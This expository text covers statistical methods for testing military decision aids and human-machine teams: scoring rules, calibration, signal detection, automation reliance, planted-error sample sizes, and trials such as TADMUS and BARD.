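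Even when the true answer is known, scoring people's probability estimates against it can favour the worse reasoner. In Edwards's example, one bag holds 70 per cent red chips and 30 per cent blue, another holds the reverse, and a coin toss selects the mostly red bag. Six draws produce five blue chips and one red. One person puts the probability of the mostly red bag at 0.45 and another at 0.05. The draws favour the mostly blue bag by (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, because there are four more blue chips than red, so the correct probability of the mostly red bag is 0.03. The person who said 0.05 used the evidence far better, even though the other gave the true answer a much higher probability. The draw was unlucky, since a mostly red bag gives five or more blue chips in six draws only about 1 per cent of the time.

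Draws of poker chips can point to the wrong hypothesis only by chance. Invented intelligence reports are worse evidence because the experimenter decides which hypothesis is true and then writes reports that seem to him to support it. Edwards warned that the connection between the reports and the hypothesis might exist only in the mind of the experimenter, or of people who share his opinions. A subject who interprets the reports differently then gets a low score for disagreeing with the experimenter.

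Edwards therefore proposed a more modest standard: among systems that eventually agree on a diagnosis, the best is the one that reaches it on the least evidence, provided it revises its diagnosis as readily as the others when the evidence starts to favor a different one. So he compared PIP with the other systems by how far their odds moved.

Edwards's standard cannot detect exaggeration. If every report has a likelihood ratio of 2, a computer that squares the ratios passes odds of 100 to 1 after four reports instead of seven. Its odds also reverse faster when the evidence turns, so his proviso does not exclude it. The standard also cannot reveal a mistake that all the systems share, such as an outdated entry in a common database. It is a reasonable way to compare systems when nobody can learn the truth. But a commander with an action threshold also needs to know whether contacts rated 90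 per cent likely to be hostile turn out to be hostile nine times in ten.

### Scoring stated probabilities

Luck matters less over many cases whose truth eventually becomes known. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In Edwards's single unlucky case, the person who said 0.45 scores (1 − 0.45)² = 0.30 and the person who said 0.05 scores 0.90. If the correct probability is q and someone states p, the average score over many such cases is

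average score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

With q at 0.03, this comes to about 0.21 for the person who said 0.45 and 0.03 for the person who said 0.05, so the better reasoner has the lower average score in the long run. The average is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call such a score proper, because nobody can expect to improve it by misstating their opinion. The measure in the Ohio State experiments, the average probability given to the truth, was not proper, and evaluators could expect to score higher by overstating their confidence.

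Brier scores can look excellent when the event is rare. If one contact in 200 is hostile, a program that assigns a probability of 0.5 per cent to every contact scores 0.005 without examining any of them. A tester should therefore always report the score of such a program for comparison. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a contact proves hostile, a system that gave it 1 per cent scores 0.98 and one that gave it 0.01 per cent scores 1.00, although their odds differ by a factor of about 100. The logarithmic score, minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what turned out to be true, is also proper and separates the two systems, with scores of 4.6 and 9.2.

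Calibration is a more direct check. The tester takes all the contacts to which a system gave about the same probability of being hostile and counts how many were. Suppose 50 contacts received about 90 per cent and only 35 were hostile. A commander with an action threshold of 85 per cent would have fired on all 50, expecting five mistakes and making 15. But good calibration is not enough, because the program that gives every contact 0.5 per cent is perfectly calibrated.

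### Sensitivity, speed and reliance

Many trials record only whether a crew treated each contact as hostile. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar, separates how well a crew can tell threats from harmless contacts (its sensitivity) from how willing it is to call something a threat (its response bias). Let H be the share of threats it calls hostile and F the share of harmless contacts it calls hostile. The usual measures are

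sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. A crew that detects 90 per cent of threats with 20 per cent false alarms has a d′ of 2.12, as does a crew that detects 80 per cent with 10 per cent false alarms. Their biases are −0.22 and +0.22, so the second crew differs only in being more reluctant to call a contact hostile. If a new display moved a crew from 90 and 20 per cent to 80 and 10 per cent, it would halve the false alarms without helping anyone tell a fighter from an airliner, and an order to be more careful might have had the same effect.

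Average decision times are misleading if the tester leaves out crews that had not decided by the deadline. Suppose that six of ten unaided crews decide in an average of 100 seconds and the other four are still undecided at a deadline of 220 seconds. With a computer aid, all ten crews decide, in an average of 140 seconds. If the tester compares only the crews that decided, the aid appears to slow people down. Counting the four undecided crews at 220 seconds raises the unaided average to 148 seconds, which is still too low because those crews would have taken longer than 220 seconds.

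To measure reliance, testers need to count separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose a machine is right in 90 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers.

| Crew | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Follows advice overall | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| B | 100% | 35% | 93.5% | 96.5% |

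Both crews follow the machine equally often, but crew A does worse than the machine alone and crew B does much better. If m is the machine's accuracy, a the rate of following right advice and b the rate of following wrong advice, the crew improves on the machine only when

(1 − m) × (1 − b) > m × (1 − a)

This rule becomes harder to satisfy as the machine improves. When the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, a crew that catches every error but also rejects 1.1 per cent of the machine's right answers will lower the overall accuracy. The rule counts all mistakes equally, so a service that considers some errors much worse than others should weight them accordingly.

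### Person alone, machine alone and both together

A trial that compares people with and without a machine can show that the machine helps them. But the point of requiring human approval is to get better decisions than the machine would make alone, and to test that, the tester must also run the machine by itself on the same cases. In a simulation this takes almost no extra effort and puts nobody at risk, even if the service would never let the machine act alone in real operations.

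The comparison also needs several deadlines. The following percentages of correct answers are invented.

| Deadline | Person alone | Machine alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 60% | 80% | 77% |
| 2 minutes | 76% | 80% | 84% |
| 10 minutes | 90% | 80% | 88% |

A trial held only at two minutes would favour the team of person and machine. At 30 seconds the person lowers the machine's accuracy, and at ten minutes the person does better without the machine.

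Finally, the tester has to plant machine errors, because a good machine makes too few of its own to show how people respond to them. To measure automation bias, some planted errors should conflict with other evidence on the operator's screens, such as a "descending" label on an aircraft whose altitude is rising. Others should be consistent with every source available to the operator, as was nearly the case for the Patriot crews. Even alert operators will miss most of these, and the results show how much harm a human check cannot prevent.

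*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is the largest review of experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

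The average combines gains and losses. Adding the AI improved performance by about 0.46 standard deviations over people alone when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people reduced performance by about 0.54 compared with the AI alone. A likely explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the machine is wrong. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed some gains. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference.

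The results varied widely between experiments, and few of the tasks resembled air defence. Still, the results weaken the assumption that a person and a machine together must perform at least as well as either alone.

Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found the same pattern with a newer model. They gave 50 doctors written medical cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only their usual references, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The comparison somewhat favoured GPT-4, because the researchers had written a careful prompt for it, while the doctors using it had to write their own. But military operators might use a system no more skilfully than these doctors did.

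### The TADMUS trials

The United States Navy began its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program in response to the downing of Flight 655. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) describe a display for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer. They designed it to rearrange data that the ship's systems already held, hoping this would make the data easier to use quickly, and they deliberately avoided automating the decision.

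In earlier tests, experienced officers confused one contact's number with another's, such as 7003 with 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of a contact regardless of later evidence. The new display therefore showed each contact's past altitude and range, along with how far its weapons and the ship's could reach. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions needed to accept it. For example, an officer might have to assume that a contact was armed to treat it as a threat, and he could send a friendly aircraft to check.

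Eight expert command teams tested an early prototype in a six-station simulator. Hutchins and Kowalski had used the same laboratory for earlier research in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, in which many ambiguous contacts appeared in a short time. After training and two practice scenarios, each team completed two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, for a total of 32 runs. The experimenters varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

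| Measure | Effect of adding the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts named early and midway | More |
| Critical contacts named late | No difference |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More |
| Warnings to contacts, and illuminating them with radar | No difference |
| Messages passing on sensor data | Fewer |
| Share of messages about critical contacts | No reliable difference |

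The officers were looking at the prototype in 66 per cent of the one-minute checks, and they rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. Recognising the important contacts sooner would help because it leaves more time for every later step. The gain is more persuasive because these experienced officers already knew their own displays well.

The findings on defensive action are harder to interpret. Morrison and colleagues reported how often teams acted against imminent threats but not how often they took the same actions against harmless contacts. Nobody can calculate d′ without that second rate, so the prototype may have helped officers recognise threats, or it may have made them readier to act against everything. The warnings and radar illuminations don't show which happened, because the experts who assessed the runs disagreed about whether those steps were a good sign. A commander who held back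 might have correctly judged a contact harmless.

The scoring also relied on expert opinion. Five specialists had decided which contacts were critical, so a team that noticed something they had missed would have lost marks. Assessors judged the teams' actions against the rules of engagement.

The statistics probably make the evidence look slightly stronger than it was. The fall in messages about sensor data had a t value of 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom, just above the 2.13 needed for significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The test appears to assume 16 independent comparisons, but there were only eight teams, for which the required value is 2.36. The summary also reports significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, but the detailed results show no overall change, only fewer messages about certain subjects such as speed, altitude and electronic signals.

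TADMUS did not test the machine alone or include planted errors. That was reasonable for a display meant to support officers, and the results are good evidence that better presentation helps a command team follow a crowded situation. The experiments did not test how the team would respond if the display's assessment were wrong. The National Research Council's *Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines* (2014) later found that more information is not enough to improve complex decisions, which is consistent with the Navy's choice to reorganise the data it already had.

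### The BARD experiment

Among modern systems tested in a controlled trial, BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) is the most similar to a PIP. Its users build a Bayesian network of a problem, and a computer does the calculations. They work in small groups by the Delphi method, in which anonymous members answer separately, see one another's work and then revise their own. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, paid for BARD and three rival systems. Its own trial of all four collapsed because so many unpaid volunteers dropped out.

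*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) describes a smaller trial that the BARD team ran next, with paid participants. The researchers randomly assigned 198 of the 256 initial participants to use BARD in 25 teams of six to nine, and the other 58 to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks, participants wrote reports on three problems. One involved two possible causes of the same event, where learning that one occurred makes the other less likely. Another involved evidence from sources that shared errors, as two operators reading the same radar screen would.

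Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for specific observations that a sound explanation should contain. BARD teams earned an average of 41 per cent of the available points, compared with 17 per cent for people working alone. Glass's Δ, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of the comparison group, was 1.6 for the first problem, 2.2 for the second and 1.4 for the third. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect.

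To make the test fair, the experimenters taught the comparison group pen-and-paper methods that could, in principle, solve every problem exactly. They also worried that markers would recognise BARD's report template, so they disguised 30 reports as coming from the other condition. They found no sign that the format affected the marks.

However, the trial tested BARD as a whole, and each BARD report was written by a team, with an average of 5.2 members active each week. A group using ordinary software might also have beaten people working alone. The researchers thought such a group was highly unlikely to match BARD, but they did not test one.

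An earlier experiment by the same project offers a partial check, because individuals used the software without a team. They earned 48 per cent of the points, compared with 32 per cent for people using a word processor. This is evidence that the networks themselves are useful, but much weaker evidence that the teams are. BARD's teams scored seven percentage points lower than the earlier solo users. The researchers cited BARD's larger effect as evidence that collaboration helped, but the effect was larger because BARD's comparison group scored 15 percentage points lower than the earlier one. The earlier participants also worked in a laboratory and could earn bonuses for good answers.

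The problems gave BARD's users the probabilities. The users had to work out which events depended on which, enter the numbers and explain the result. The experiment therefore supports machine aggregation and explicit networks, but it did not test the human likelihood estimates that a PIP depends on. The researchers chose problems that suited Bayesian networks. They expected BARD's advantage to grow as the second and third problems became more complicated, but it grew slightly in one and not detectably in the other.

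The trial's relevance to urgent decisions is limited too. BARD teams met for two hours and could continue for the rest of the week. About half the participants had left by the end. The experimenters argued that these departures mattered little, because IARPA wanted an optional tool and analysts who disliked it would simply not use it. A navy could not rely on that argument, because its officers on watch have to use whatever system is installed.

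### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose operators catch every one of 300 planted errors. If they really miss 1 per cent of such errors and each case is independent, the chance of a perfect result is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

With a true miss rate of 1 per cent, a test of 300 independent cases would still show no misses about one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, if n independent cases produce no misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n.

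A realistic trial is much smaller. If 24 operators each meet five planted errors, there are 120 observations, and no failures would still allow a true rate of 2.5 per cent. But an operator who checks one recommendation carefully is likely to check the next, so the five observations from one person are not independent. When the correlation between them is ρ, the effective number of observations is

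effective n = 120 / [1 + (5 − 1) × ρ]

| Test with no failures | Effective observations | True miss rate it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 independent errors | 300 | 1% |
| 24 operators, five errors each, ρ = 0 | 120 | 2.5% |
| 24 operators, five errors each, ρ = 0.3 | 55 | 5% |
| 24 operators, five errors each, ρ = 1 | 24 | 12% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the tester would need 132 operators who each saw five errors to match 300 independent cases. If everyone saw the same five errors, the result might also not apply to other kinds of error.

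Small trials can still reveal large problems, such as a weak human check, but they cannot certify that failures are rare. Suppose that the 24 operators approve 48 of the 120 planted false alarms, or 40 per cent. With a correlation of 0.3, the true rate probably lies between about 27 and 53 per cent. If they approve 95 per cent of true alarms, an approval multiplies the odds of a threat by between 1.8 and 3.5. This estimate is imprecise, but it clearly separates these operators from hasty ones who approve 90 per cent of false alarms.

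Planting errors at a realistic rate takes time. If the machine makes one error in every 100 recommendations, an operator must judge about 500 to see five errors, which takes 100 minutes at 12 seconds each. At one error in ten, the operator needs only 50 recommendations and ten minutes, but operators who keep finding mistakes may become more watchful than they would be in service. A navy could keep the error rate realistic without long test sessions by planting occasional errors in ordinary training over many months.

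### Realism

Edwards used students partly because he could control what they knew, which he couldn't do with experts. Serving officers can give quite different results. In *Inference in the Wild*, McAnally, Davey and colleagues had 19 Australian fighter pilots identify aircraft in a simple cockpit simulation. The pilots asked for one piece of information at a time and showed how probable they thought it was that the aircraft was friendly, neutral or hostile. On average, they revised their opinions by nearly the amount Bayes's theorem requires, without the strong conservatism of the students in the poker-chip experiments.

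The average concealed large disagreements. Given the same evidence in one scenario, one pilot put the probability that the aircraft was hostile at 0.81, while another put the probability that it was friendly at 0.83. The results of a test with only a few officers could therefore depend heavily on which officers took part. In 53 per cent of trials, pilots left the three identities equally probable after reading about the stage of the war, nearby air corridors and other background that should have shaped their prior odds. The aircraft in the scenarios had no true identities, and the Bayesian standard came from the pilots' own knowledge and answers, so it could show whether their reasoning was consistent but not whether they would have identified real aircraft correctly.

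In some experiments, operators are told how often the machine errs, which they would rarely know in war. Withholding the error rate is also a problem, because operators will guess it from their experience with other systems. A better test would include some operators who are told the correct rate, some who aren't told any rate, and some who are told a rate that becomes wrong halfway through the test.

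Recorded air traffic could replace some of the invented scenarios. Airliners supply real tracks with known identities, and exercise flights can stand in for attackers. A random sample will contain few unusual cases, so McAnally and colleagues added 19 scenarios of their own to the 20 they had drawn at random from their network. Adding unusual cases makes a test more demanding but distorts the average score. If operators are right in 98 per cent of ordinary cases and 60 per cent of unusual ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives an average of 79 per cent. In service, where perhaps one case in 100 is unusual, the average would be nearly 98 per cent. Errors in the unusual cases may be the ones that start a war, so the tester should report results for the two kinds of case separately.

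Field trials are more realistic than simulations, but the tester has less control and can rarely repeat the same situation with and without the machine. *Decisions, Decisions ... and Even More Decisions* (Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, 2010) describes a live field trial used to assess a digital planning system for land warfare. It notes that people often claim, without proper testing, that such systems improve decisions.

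Even a well-run trial can overstate a system's ability if the system is chosen for its high score. Suppose that six systems each have a true success rate of 80 per cent and each attempt 30 problems. If their errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 89 per cent on average, through luck alone. The DASH 3 figure of 97 per cent was the score of the best of several machines, so luck probably raised it somewhat. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the winner on one set of problems and publishing its score on a new set.
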